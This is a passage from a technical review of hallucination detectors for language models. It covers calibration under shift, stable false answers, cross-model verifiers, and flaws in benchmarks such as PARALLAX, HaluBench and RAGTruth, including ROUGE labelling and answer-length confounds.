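All these guarantees assume that calibration answers and new answers are exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without changing the probabilities. A change of topic or settings can break this assumption. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, used conformal calibration to pick sets of multiple-choice options that should include the right one 90% of the time. When they calibrated and tested eight small models under the same settings, the sets included it 90.2% of the time. When only the temperature or numerical precision differed between calibration and testing, the figure fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst.

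Those tests didn't involve hallucination detectors, but a detector that samples answers should be at least as sensitive to a change of temperature, because temperature directly affects how much the answers vary. As a precaution, Doula and Mühlhäuser propose calibrating under every setting that might be used and keeping the most cautious threshold, which for a detector means more false alarms. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones, which brought the success rate closer to its target when the subject changed.

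True claims can also trigger more false alarms when there are errors nearby. *GridAnchor* (2026) checks the claims of AI agents that run energy systems, using a conformal threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. The actual rate was 5.07% at time steps without an error, but 16.74% for true claims made at the same step as a false one. A detector that checks claims one by one might have a similar problem with a paragraph that mixes facts and errors.

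Thresholds also carry over poorly between models. At a threshold of 0.5, SAC3 flags 97.0% of false senator answers with GPT-3.5, but Zhang and colleagues report 61.6% with GPT-4 and 66.3% with PaLM 2, apparently on the same all-false test. The effect of a threshold also depends on the number of rewordings. Suppose each rewording of a question the model can answer has an independent 10% chance of producing a conflict, through a bad rewording or a judging error. A threshold of 0.3 then flags 7% of true answers with ten rewordings, because three conflicts are needed, but 27% with three rewordings, because one conflict is enough.

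In internal detectors, a JSD that is typical at layer 20 may be unusual at layer 5. A detector that warns when any layer crosses a common threshold also has a chance of raising a false alarm at every layer. Converting each layer's score to a p-value would put the layers on the same scale, and Li and colleagues' procedure could then combine the p-values.

Some detectors also need a threshold to compute the score. A detector that clusters answers by similarity needs a cut-off for how similar two answers must be to count as the same. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) varied this cut-off from 0.80 to 0.98 to measure how much it affected the AUROC. Changing the cut-off changes the scores, so the warning threshold needs recalibrating.

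### A baseline for ordinary variation

Some disagreement occurs even when the prompt stays the same, so a raw disagreement rate can be misleading. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* reports experiments in which GPT-4o-mini's output became its next input for 30 steps. Two runs counted as divergent if they ended in different clusters of similar texts. The divergence rate between unchanged runs was 35%. Inserting 400 tokens of new text raised it to about 67%, so the insertion accounted for only about 32 points. The 35% isn't an estimate for single questions, because small differences can build up over 30 steps.

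Some variation can remain even at temperature zero. In *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026), repeated runs of a system that searches old conversations selected exactly the same items for 91.7% to 99.1% of questions.

Subtracting such a baseline, as the study of recursive loops recommends, isolates the effect of wording. If answers to a question conflict 35% of the time when it is repeated and 40% when it is reworded, rewording adds only 5 percentage points. But subtracting each question's own baseline could make a hallucination detector worse. A guessing model's answers may vary as much between repetitions as between wordings, and the subtraction would then remove the evidence of guessing. A safer baseline is the disagreement on questions the model reliably answers correctly, since the threshold has to exceed that level to avoid false alarms.

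### Retrieving documents or refusing to answer

The best threshold also depends on what happens after a warning. Let p be the probability that an answer is false, g the chance that retrieved documents correct a false answer, and s the chance that they spoil a true one. Ignoring the cost of the search, retrieval raises the expected number of correct answers when

p > s / (s + g).

If documents correct 30% of false answers and spoil 5% of true ones, the system should retrieve whenever p exceeds 14%. If they spoil 20%, the threshold rises to 40%. *Probing-RAG* (2024) reports similar losses. Gemma-2b, a small Google model, lost between 7% and 25% of the answers it could get right on its own when it used an earlier system, Adaptive-RAG. Some designers therefore have their systems retrieve rarely. The system in *When Retrieval Helps* (2026), which answers mental-health questions, retrieves documents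 for only 9% of questions in its main test.

When a warning is wrong, refusing to answer always loses a true answer. If a true answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a false answer −w, the system should refuse when p, the probability that the answer is false, exceeds 1/(1 + w). This threshold is 50% if a false answer does as much harm as a true one does good, and 10% if it does nine times as much. A trivia game could therefore retrieve documents at 14% and refuse only at 50%, while a medical service might refuse at a probability below 14%.

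Both rules need a probability, and a raw score is seldom one. In *HalluScan* (2026), a detector labelled SC, apparently for self-consistency, gave most answers scores between 0.05 and 0.20, but 39% to 69% of the answers in that range were hallucinated. A system that treated those scores as probabilities would almost never refuse at a threshold of 50%, even where most of the answers were false. To correct this, developers can use labelled answers to measure the share of false answers near each score. If the system retrieves documents before deciding whether to refuse, it needs a second set of labelled answers, generated with retrieved documents, because retrieval changes both the scores and the share of false answers.

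## False answers that stay the same and true answers that vary

A threshold can't separate false answers from true ones if both get the same score. This happens when a false answer is as stable as a true one, or when a true answer is as unstable as a false one. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Asked where Yazid III's father died, a model names Damascus under both wordings. | Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster, a model picks the hare under some prompts and the tortoise under others. |
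| **False** | Asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, a model keeps naming Rosa Parks. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. | Asked who composed *The Mission*, a model names James Horner in one sample and The Doors in another. The composer was Ennio Morricone. |

The Parks and hare examples come from *Rethinking Hallucinations*, and the one about *The Mission* comes from *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026). A detector that looks for disagreement flags both answers on the right and neither on the left, so it misses the error about Parks and wrongly flags the answer about the hare.

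### Defining hallucination as instability

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, remove the mismatch by counting an answer as a hallucination only if it changes between equivalent prompts. They attribute stable false answers to bias or missing knowledge. By this definition, the answer about Parks isn't a hallucination, but the one about the hare is. Stable false answers then no longer count as misses for a detector that rewords questions, but the new definition doesn't help a user tell whether an answer is true.

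Their agreement score, PC@k (paraphrase consistency), uses k rewordings of a question, each answered once under greedy decoding:

PC@k = (number of responses that match the most common response) / k.

If six of ten responses match, PC@10 is 0.6. The lowest possible score is 1/k, when all the responses differ.

Flouro and Chadwick measured this score while compressing Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. They removed parameters in stages and trained the rest to imitate a larger model. Average agreement rose from 23.8% to 55.9% once about a third of the parameters were gone. When asked for the largest planet, the original model gave answers that included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, for a PC@10 of 0.2. The compressed model gave the false answer "the largest planet is the sun" to six of the ten rewordings, which raised its score to 0.6. Flouro and Chadwick use the example to warn against judging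 a model by stability alone.

The planet question was an exception, because compression mostly made answers about facts less stable. It lowered the average PC@k score on 50 factual questions from 0.44 to 0.23, although Flouro and Chadwick describe the result as stable but wrong answers. On school mathematics the score rose slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32, which they attribute to the original model scattering its answers across different formats. PC@k can therefore change with the format of an answer as well as its content.

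### Errors that survive repetition

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied false answers that a model repeats. For each question, they took the greedy answer and sampled 15 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the false one a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1. If the model is sampled 15 times, all 15 answers are false only 3.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the false answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 answers are false 40% of the time.

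Tan and colleagues tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and SciQ. They paired each kind of error with an equal number of true answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and question sets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
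| The model's own true-or-false judgment | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Every detector did worse on self-consistent errors. Probes declined the least, but their scores still fell by 0.06 to 0.14 when they were trained and tested on the same question set. Self-consistent errors therefore seem to resemble true answers even in the model's hidden states.

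Larger models don't appear to make fewer self-consistent errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of these errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. Suppose a small model makes 400 self-consistent errors and 1,200 inconsistent ones, and a large model makes 400 of each. The self-consistent share doubles from 25% to 50%, so a resampling detector would miss a larger share of the large model's errors. The two sets of 400 may involve different questions, since the larger model may correct some of the smaller model's repeated errors and repeat a single wrong answer where the smaller model's wrong answers varied.

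### How much of the gap comes from the selection

Semantic entropy scores very low partly because Tan and colleagues kept only errors whose samples all agreed, and semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples. If every selected error has an entropy of 0, none can score higher than a true answer, so the AUROC comes entirely from ties, which count as half. If 90% of the true answers also have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is 0.45. *TrAC* (2026), which proposes another way to measure confidence, similarly points out that a unanimous vote assigns the same confidence to a repeated error as to a reliably correct answer.

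Darshan and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap remains without this circularity. They drew three samples per question from four models and separated the errors in which at least two samples agreed from those in which all three differed. The AUROC of a disagreement score was 0.35 to 0.46 lower for the repeated errors. But that score was almost the same quantity as the one they had used to sort the errors (the correlations between the two were −0.94 to −1.00).

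They kept the same two groups and scored the full responses by word overlap and by the similarity of sentence vectors. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 with word overlap, and to between 0.08 and 0.26 with sentence vectors. These scores still came from the samples that had defined the groups. For one model, they drew 18 samples per question, used nine to sort the errors and scored the other nine. The word-overlap gap was 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on PopQA, with 50 questions in each set. Repeated errors do seem harder to detect, but by less than in the raw comparison.

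The share of errors that count as repeated also depends on how researchers decide whether two answers match. Darshan and colleagues first compared the words in short answers, and 59–77% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors counted as repeated. When they required each answer to entail the other, the share fell to 23–42%.

### What share rewording would expose

Tan and colleagues repeated each prompt but never reworded it, so some of the self-consistent errors they found might change under a new wording, as ChatGPT's answer about 3691 did. Measuring that share would require collecting errors that persist under resampling, rewording the questions, and counting how many answers change. The same test would be needed for equally stable true answers, because a detector is useful only if true answers change less often than false ones.

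The closest figures come from Kim and colleagues, who studied all wrong answers, including those that already varied under resampling. They tested rewordings, different instructions and different sampling settings on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. With ten rewordings per question, the model gave the right answer under at least one condition for 62% of the questions it had first answered wrongly. For 36%, every answer was wrong and the model never expressed uncertainty. For the other 2%, it never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once.

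A detector might catch fewer than 62% of errors, because some of the corrections may have come from a new instruction or sampling setting, and the right answer was usually rare. For the median correctable question, only 13% of rewordings produced the right answer with Llama 3.1 8B and 17% with Gemma 3 12B. If each rewording has an independent 15% chance of producing the right answer, three rewordings have a 39% chance of producing it at least once, and ten have an 80% chance.

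The detector could also catch some of the remaining 36%, because Kim and colleagues require those answers to be wrong under every condition but not to be the same. If a model names James Horner under one wording and The Doors under another, both answers are wrong, but the detector can still flag them because they differ.

A simple instruction affected these errors more than rewording did. When Kim and colleagues added a prompt that invited the model to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors with no correct answer and no expressed uncertainty fell from 36% to 4%. A question left this group if the model admitted uncertainty even once, under any condition. The labels cover only questions that the model first answered wrongly, so they don't show how often the same instruction would make it withhold a right answer. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed, on average, half of the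 remaining 4%.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it otherwise answers correctly. They took questions that a model answered correctly every time and put new text in front of them, in one version a child's request for help with a school project and in another a story about two students taking a test. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated errors from right answers. Resampling the new prompt could easily miss such an error, but asking the plain question again would expose it. However, these prompts add text rather than just rewording the question, and the story also contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

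Other errors may survive any faithful rewording because the words that cause them have to stay. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt about a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. Asked to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, the model picks Clapton, although he was associated with the All-Stars. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model links the record label more strongly to Clapton, and that this link outweighs the condition that rules him out. A faithful rewording would still have to name the label.

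Tong and colleagues' own detector removes influential keywords and checks how the model's preference changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists that the model had the knowledge to answer. They also trained three models further on facts about fictional people, and found that repeating a fact more often in training shifted later answers towards the person it described. This supports the idea that frequent associations in the training data can produce stable errors.

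Rewording the prompt may not always add much to resampling. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) compares several detectors that draw repeated answers. One of them, SPUQ, also alters the prompt, but it did not consistently outperform the others.

Rewording may reveal less inconsistency in stronger models. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini answered almost all rewordings of a yes-or-no question the same way, while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. The questions were artificial reasoning problems, so the results may differ for factual questions. Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, but their two models date from 2024 and 2025, so their 62% figure is a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

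### The same accuracy with different answers

*Rethinking Hallucinations* introduces the term "prompt multiplicity" for prompts that give a model similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. The researchers tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions and measured the share of questions on which the chosen answer changed at least once across versions of the prompt. The table shows three of the models, with the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts after the ± sign. Med-HALT is a set of medical questions.

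| Model | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT answers that change | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-3B | 28.0% ± 1.4 | 70.1% | 25.6% ± 1.2 | 16.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% |

The two Llama models had nearly the same accuracy on Med-HALT, but the older one changed its answer to about twice as many questions. Ten of the 16 models changed more than half of their Med-HALT answers. On TruthfulQA, only 14% to 23% of answers changed, and most wrong answers stayed the same.

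This contrast fits TruthfulQA's focus on common misconceptions, but some of it could come from how the researchers varied the prompts. They shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT and the six example questions before the real one for TruthfulQA, and didn't reword the questions in either set. A model that tends to pick whichever option comes second will change its answer whenever the options move, while a new order of examples may hardly affect it.

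A model can keep giving the same wrong answer without having learned a falsehood. One Med-HALT question asks for the diagnosis of a child with a rash and refers to an image that the model never received. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could only guess from the text, but it kept choosing atypical hand-foot-mouth disease instead of the correct answer, Stevens–Johnson syndrome.

The paper's best-known claim is that detectors "detect consistency, not correctness". To test this, the researchers computed four detection scores from the standard prompt, including perplexity and the model's own judgment of its answer. For each of the 16 models, they tested whether each score's average differed between correct and incorrect answers. They then repeated the test for stable and unstable answers, counting an answer as stable if the answers to two randomly chosen prompts agreed at least 80% of the time. The next table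 shows how many tests were significant at the 0.05 level.

| Questions | Correct against incorrect | Stable against unstable |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The claim holds up well on TruthfulQA but not on the other two sets, where six of the eight correctness tests were significant. On Wiki-FACTOR, which uses statements based on Wikipedia, the model's own judgment differed clearly with correctness (p = 0.001) and less clearly with consistency (p = 0.058). A fairer summary is that these scores follow consistency more reliably than correctness, especially on questions about common misconceptions.

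The p-values also don't measure how well a detector works. A tiny difference can be significant if it goes the same way in nearly all the models, and the researchers acknowledge that their averages may understate the scores' predictive power. It is also puzzling that only four of the 12 correctness tests remained significant when they lowered the stability threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, since whether an answer is correct shouldn't depend on that threshold.

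### Consulting a second model

If a model keeps repeating an error, another model may not share it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The figure comes from a single pair of models, and the Llama model is much larger.

Darshan and colleagues compared two models of similar size, LLaDA and Dream, and found 347 questions that both got wrong. LLaDA repeated its wrong answer on 248 of them, but Dream repeated a wrong answer on only 67 of those 248. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. The correct answer is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. Comparing the two models' answers would expose LLaDA's error even though neither gave the correct answer.

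Tan and colleagues use the second model, the verifier, without asking it to write anything. They pass the question and the first model's answer through the verifier and train a probe on its hidden states. The combined score is

score = (1 − λ) · s_M + λ · s_V,

where s_M comes from a probe on the original model, s_V from the probe on the verifier, and λ is a weight chosen on labelled answers. If s_M is 0.2, s_V is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the score is 0.55. This takes one pass through the verifier, whereas the verifier in SAC3 has to answer the question and all its rewordings.

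The cross-model probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different sets. Tan and colleagues also compared verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, where a probe on the original model alone scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Combined score | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
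| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The large verifiers did almost as well alone as when combined with the original model, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best weighting gave the original model zero weight. Much of their benefit probably comes from being stronger models. The small Llama is better evidence that a different perspective helps, because its probe alone did slightly worse than the original model's but still improved the combined score.

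A second model is less useful when both have learned the same misconception. Models from different companies train on much of the same public text, so two of them may both name Rosa Parks. Tan and colleagues measured the 9.6% overlap on ordinary factual questions, and the overlap could be much higher on a set like TruthfulQA. Their probe might still help if the verifier's hidden states contain signs of the error that don't appear in its answers, but they didn't test it on common misconceptions. For such errors, checking a reliable source is safer than asking another model.

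### True answers that vary

True answers can vary when a question has more than one. If a user asks for an American who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, a model might name Richard Feynman under one wording and Albert Michelson under another. A detector would count this as a contradiction unless its comparison step allowed for several right answers. Asking for a complete list, or for the winner in a particular year, would make disagreement a better sign of hallucination.

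Other true answers vary because the model's recall depends on the wording. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model which answers a question correctly but fails on a rewording may have the relevant knowledge without being able to state it reliably. Kim and colleagues' results show how this can mislead a detector. If only 15% of wordings produce the right answer, a user who types one of them gets a true answer that the answers to most rewordings will contradict. The detector gives the true answer a high hallucination score, and a majority vote would replace it with a false answer if most of the other wordings produced the same one. Simhi and colleagues likewise found many correct answers with low certainty among questions that the model reliably answered correctly under the plain prompt.

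False alarms of this kind can be very common. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about medical images. On a set of chest X-rays, 78.7% of the model's answers were correct, but rewording the questions changed 74% of all its answers. Even if all the wrong answers changed, at least 52.7% of all answers were both correct and unstable. A detector that flagged any change would therefore flag at least two-thirds of the correct answers. Further training reduced the share of answers that changed from 74% to 13%, so the instability wasn't an unavoidable result of the questions.

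*Rethinking Hallucinations* argues that an unstable correct answer deserves as much caution as an unstable false one, because another prompt could have produced a false answer. This rule makes sense for judging a model, since users phrase questions in many ways. It is less helpful to someone who already has the correct answer, because a warning may lead them to discard it.

Retrieving documents can also make a stable true answer vary. In one Wiki-FACTOR example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost always chose the correct statement, that a man had trained the Croatian national boxing team. The chance that two wordings gave the same answer was 0.82. With a search step added, different wordings brought up different documents, some irrelevant, and the chance fell to 0.49. A detector that runs a new search for each wording may therefore measure instability in the search as well as in the model.

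## What benchmarks show about detectors that read internal states

A detector's AUROC depends on the test set as well as the detector. Suppose the true answers in a test set average five words and the false ones 15. A program that only counts words would have a high AUROC. A probe might too, because hidden states also reflect an answer's length, so its score wouldn't show that it had found any sign of falsehood.

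### Clues in the question and the prompt

Sometimes the question alone is enough to predict whether a model will answer correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, gave Llama-3-8B short factual questions from the ParaRel dataset. The model got most questions right in some subject areas and most wrong in others. A probe could therefore predict errors by recognizing the topic, without detecting whether the model knew a particular fact. To correct for this, Seo and colleagues estimate how well the question alone predicts errors and subtract that from the detector's score. If a probe scores 0.80 and the question alone scores 0.75, only the 0.05 difference counts as evidence that the probe reads the model's knowledge.

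A prompt that contains the answer is an even bigger clue. Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu investigate this problem in *PARALLAX*, which covers 22 detection methods, 12 open models and six test sets. Llama-3.3-70B is the only model on which they ran all 22 methods. They report that the prompt includes both a correct answer and a false one in four of the test sets: HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical set MedHallu and a set of legal questions.

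To measure the effect, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline called TXTEMB, which scores how similar an answer's words are to those of the reference answer. It never runs a language model, but its AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Their own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval. When they repeated the test with answers the model had written freely, DRIFT fell to 0.62.

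That fall is better evidence of a problem than TXTEMB's high score. TXTEMB uses the reference answer, so its success doesn't prove that a detector relied on the same clue. The published formula also compares the false answer with the reference, which gives one number per pair and can't rank one answer above the other, so the actual calculation must have been somewhat different. The flaw may lie partly in how the study used HaluEval, because *HaluEval* (2023) suggests showing a model a question with a single answer.

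### What the 22 methods scored

Hussain and Kantarcioglu give the most weight to the two remaining sets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, because they believe the model writes its own answers in these sets. The table shows some of the AUROCs they report for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | Trained on labelled answers | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
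| DRIFT | Yes | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT-concat | Yes | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | Yes | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MIND | No | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | No | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| INSIDE | No | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift (simplified) | No | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| TXTEMB | No | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, reads the hidden state of the answer's last token at one layer. DRIFT (unrelated to Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector of the same name) averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each of four upper layers, then gives a classifier the difference between the averages for each pair of layers. DRIFT-concat instead gives the classifier the averages themselves, from three of those layers.

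SAPLMA and DRIFT both average 0.879 on HaluBench across all 12 models. DRIFT-concat averages 0.883, so comparing layers seems to add nothing to reading them. Algebra helps to explain why. If a and b are the states at two layers, a linear classifier with weights w can compute

w · (b − a) = w · b − w · a

from the separate states. The subtraction therefore provides no new information. DRIFT also includes the cosine similarity and distance between each pair of layers, which a linear classifier can't compute for itself, but they don't seem to help much either.

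Hussain and Kantarcioglu summarize the detectors' performance more harshly than their results justify. On RAGTruth, their table gives 0.78 for activation variance, which measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for PRISM, although they write that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57. On HaluBench, MIND and HaloScope reach 0.67, although they describe the methods trained without labels as near chance, which fits INSIDE and SelfCheckGPT. Even with only 100 test answers, half of them false, 0.67 would be almost three standard errors above chance. HalluShift's 0.31 would become 0.69 if its rule were reversed.

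Other numbers in the paper conflict too. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results but 0.89 in a later table meant to verify the high scores. TXTEMB scores 0.77 on HaluBench in one place and about 0.50 in another. Conclusions that depend on a single score from this study are therefore risky.

### Who wrote the answers

RAGTruth and HaluBench both come with answers already written and labelled. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 responses in which annotators marked the unsupported words. According to *LUMINA* (2025), the responses came from six models: three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. None of these is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't describe labelling any new responses, so they presumably read Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states while it processed text written by other models.

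HaluBench is even less like free generation. *Lynx* (2024), which introduced it, explains that four of the benchmark's six sources supplied only correct answers, which GPT-4o altered slightly to make false ones. Another 10,000 of its roughly 15,000 items come from HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT wrote. A random sample of HaluBench would therefore be mostly HaluEval, one of the sets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu exclude from their conclusions.

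Two of their own results support this concern. When they trained DRIFT on one dataset and tested it on another, its best score was 0.725, for training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench. On HaluBench, their best detector needed only about 20 labelled examples to reach full performance. A classifier that learns this quickly may well be picking up a difference in style, such as how GPT-4o or ChatGPT phrases an answer. The 0.91 for SAPLMA and DRIFT is therefore weak evidence that they detect a model's own hallucinations.

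This mismatch particularly disadvantages detectors that resample. In one HaluBench example, the question is what kind of test can diagnose COVID-19, and the supplied passage gives the answer, an rRT-PCR test. If Llama-3.3-70B gives that answer in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is 0, whether the answer being judged is the correct one or a false one by GPT-4o. INSIDE has the same limitation because it compares the hidden states of several samples. It could detect Llama's own errors perfectly and still score 0.50 here. SelfCheckGPT does compare the samples with the answer being judged, so its score of 0.54 needs another explanation.

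A model's hidden states can still help judge text that the model didn't write. The observer probes of Rathmayr and colleagues did this well on RAGTruth, where SAPLMA and DRIFT did no better than guessing. One likely reason is that Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 labelled responses for training, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu used about 400. DRIFT represents each response with 49,164 numbers, so a classifier trained on so few responses can easily memorize them. Even with 15,090 responses, one observer probe ranked its training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.801 on new responses. Compressing each hidden state to 512 numbers raised this score to 0.894.

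Part of that 0.894 comes from differences between the six models that wrote the responses. Unsupported text appears in 9.3% of GPT-4's responses and 55.8% of Mistral-7B's, so a probe can score higher by recognizing which model wrote a response. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model's responses separately, the average fell to 0.857. That is still far above chance, so the near-chance scores in *PARALLAX* don't show that hidden-state detectors can't work on RAGTruth.

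### How closely the baselines match the originals

Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the official code for SelfCheckGPT but wrote their own versions of several other methods, including SAPLMA and MIND. Their version of HalluShift uses only the cosine distance between two layers, while the original by Dasgupta and colleagues uses a trained network. The 0.31 is therefore poor evidence of how well the original works.

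Some comparisons suggest that the new versions are weaker than the originals. In earlier work cited by Rathmayr and colleagues, SAPLMA scored 0.803 on RAGTruth responses from Llama models, compared with 0.46 in *PARALLAX*. *PARALLAX* also describes another method, ACT, as a logistic regression on hidden states joined from several layers. DRIFT-concat can be described in almost the same way, but it scores 0.91 on HaluBench, while ACT scores 0.62.

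Simply asking a model to judge an answer also gave very different results in different papers. In *Lynx*, Llama-3-70B judged 80.1% of HaluBench answers correctly when asked whether they fitted the passage. On a set with equal numbers of true and false answers, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got 0.60 with the newer Llama-3.3-70B. A difference in prompts might explain the gap, especially if theirs left out the passage.

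None of the 22 methods in *PARALLAX* compares reworded questions. One swaps names, changes numbers or adds negations, but only in the answer. SelfCheckGPT, INSIDE and semantic entropy repeat the same prompt. *PARALLAX* therefore doesn't directly test disagreement between wordings, and its low scores for resampling aren't a good guide to how rewording would perform. It is more relevant to detectors that compare layers, since DRIFT did no better than DRIFT-concat.

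One result conflicts with the broader idea that inconsistency reveals falsehood. On TruthfulQA, activation variance scored 0.27, which means that hidden states usually varied less for false answers than for true ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to myths that the model produces with high confidence. That explanation would fit the other evidence on learned falsehoods, but the method passes its measurements to a classifier trained on labels, which should have learned to treat low variance as a sign of falsehood. An error in the experiment is also possible.

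### Word overlap and answer length

When a model writes its own answers, researchers have to decide which ones are false. Many use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order, and count any answer that scores below 0.3 as false. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model replies "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra", only one of the nine words matches, so the reply scores 0.2 and is counted as a hallucination even though it is correct.

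In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak and colleagues relabelled answers with GPT-4o-mini as a judge and had three people check 200 of them. Agreement with the people was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often ROUGE is wrong in general.

The judge's labels lowered many detectors' scores. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions:

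| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| INSIDE | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score, but they divide the drop by the lower score. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores of perplexity and semantic entropy rose slightly under the judge's labels, so ROUGE doesn't inflate every detector's score.

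Answer length predicted hallucinations about as well as the detectors did. False answers tended to be longer, and the average length of ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.721 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.713 for Mistral-7B, using the judge's labels. Semantic entropy scored 0.773 and 0.732, and INSIDE scored 0.747 and 0.694. INSIDE's scores also correlated with length, at 0.83 and 0.89, so length could account for much of its success.

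Length is a legitimate clue if a model's false answers are longer, but a detector that relies on it will raise false alarms when a user asks for more detail. Rewording the prompt adds a further risk because it can change the answer's length. "Name the capital of Australia" may draw one word, and "Can you tell me about Australia's capital?" a paragraph. Researchers can check whether a detector relies on length by comparing answers of similar length. When Rathmayr and colleagues did so, their best probe's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.881, although length alone scored 0.664.

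Refusals can also inflate a detector's score. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations, and Kim and colleagues found that detectors flag expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. Refusals are also easy to detect from a model's internal states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to separate upcoming refusals from wrong answers before the model had written a word, and it reached an AUROC of 0.944. A detector could therefore score well by finding answers such as "I don't know", which users can recognize without a detector.

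### Designing a fair test

A fair test of rewording would compare it with repeating the same prompt, using the same model, questions, answers and number of extra runs. A test of internal detectors would also keep the token, layers and divergence measure the same. Four comparisons would cover the main claims.

| Comparison | What changes between runs | What the detector measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt | Random draws | Whether the answers differ in meaning |
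| Reworded prompt, answers | Wording | Whether the answers differ in meaning |
| Reworded prompt, internal | Wording | JSD between wordings at one layer |
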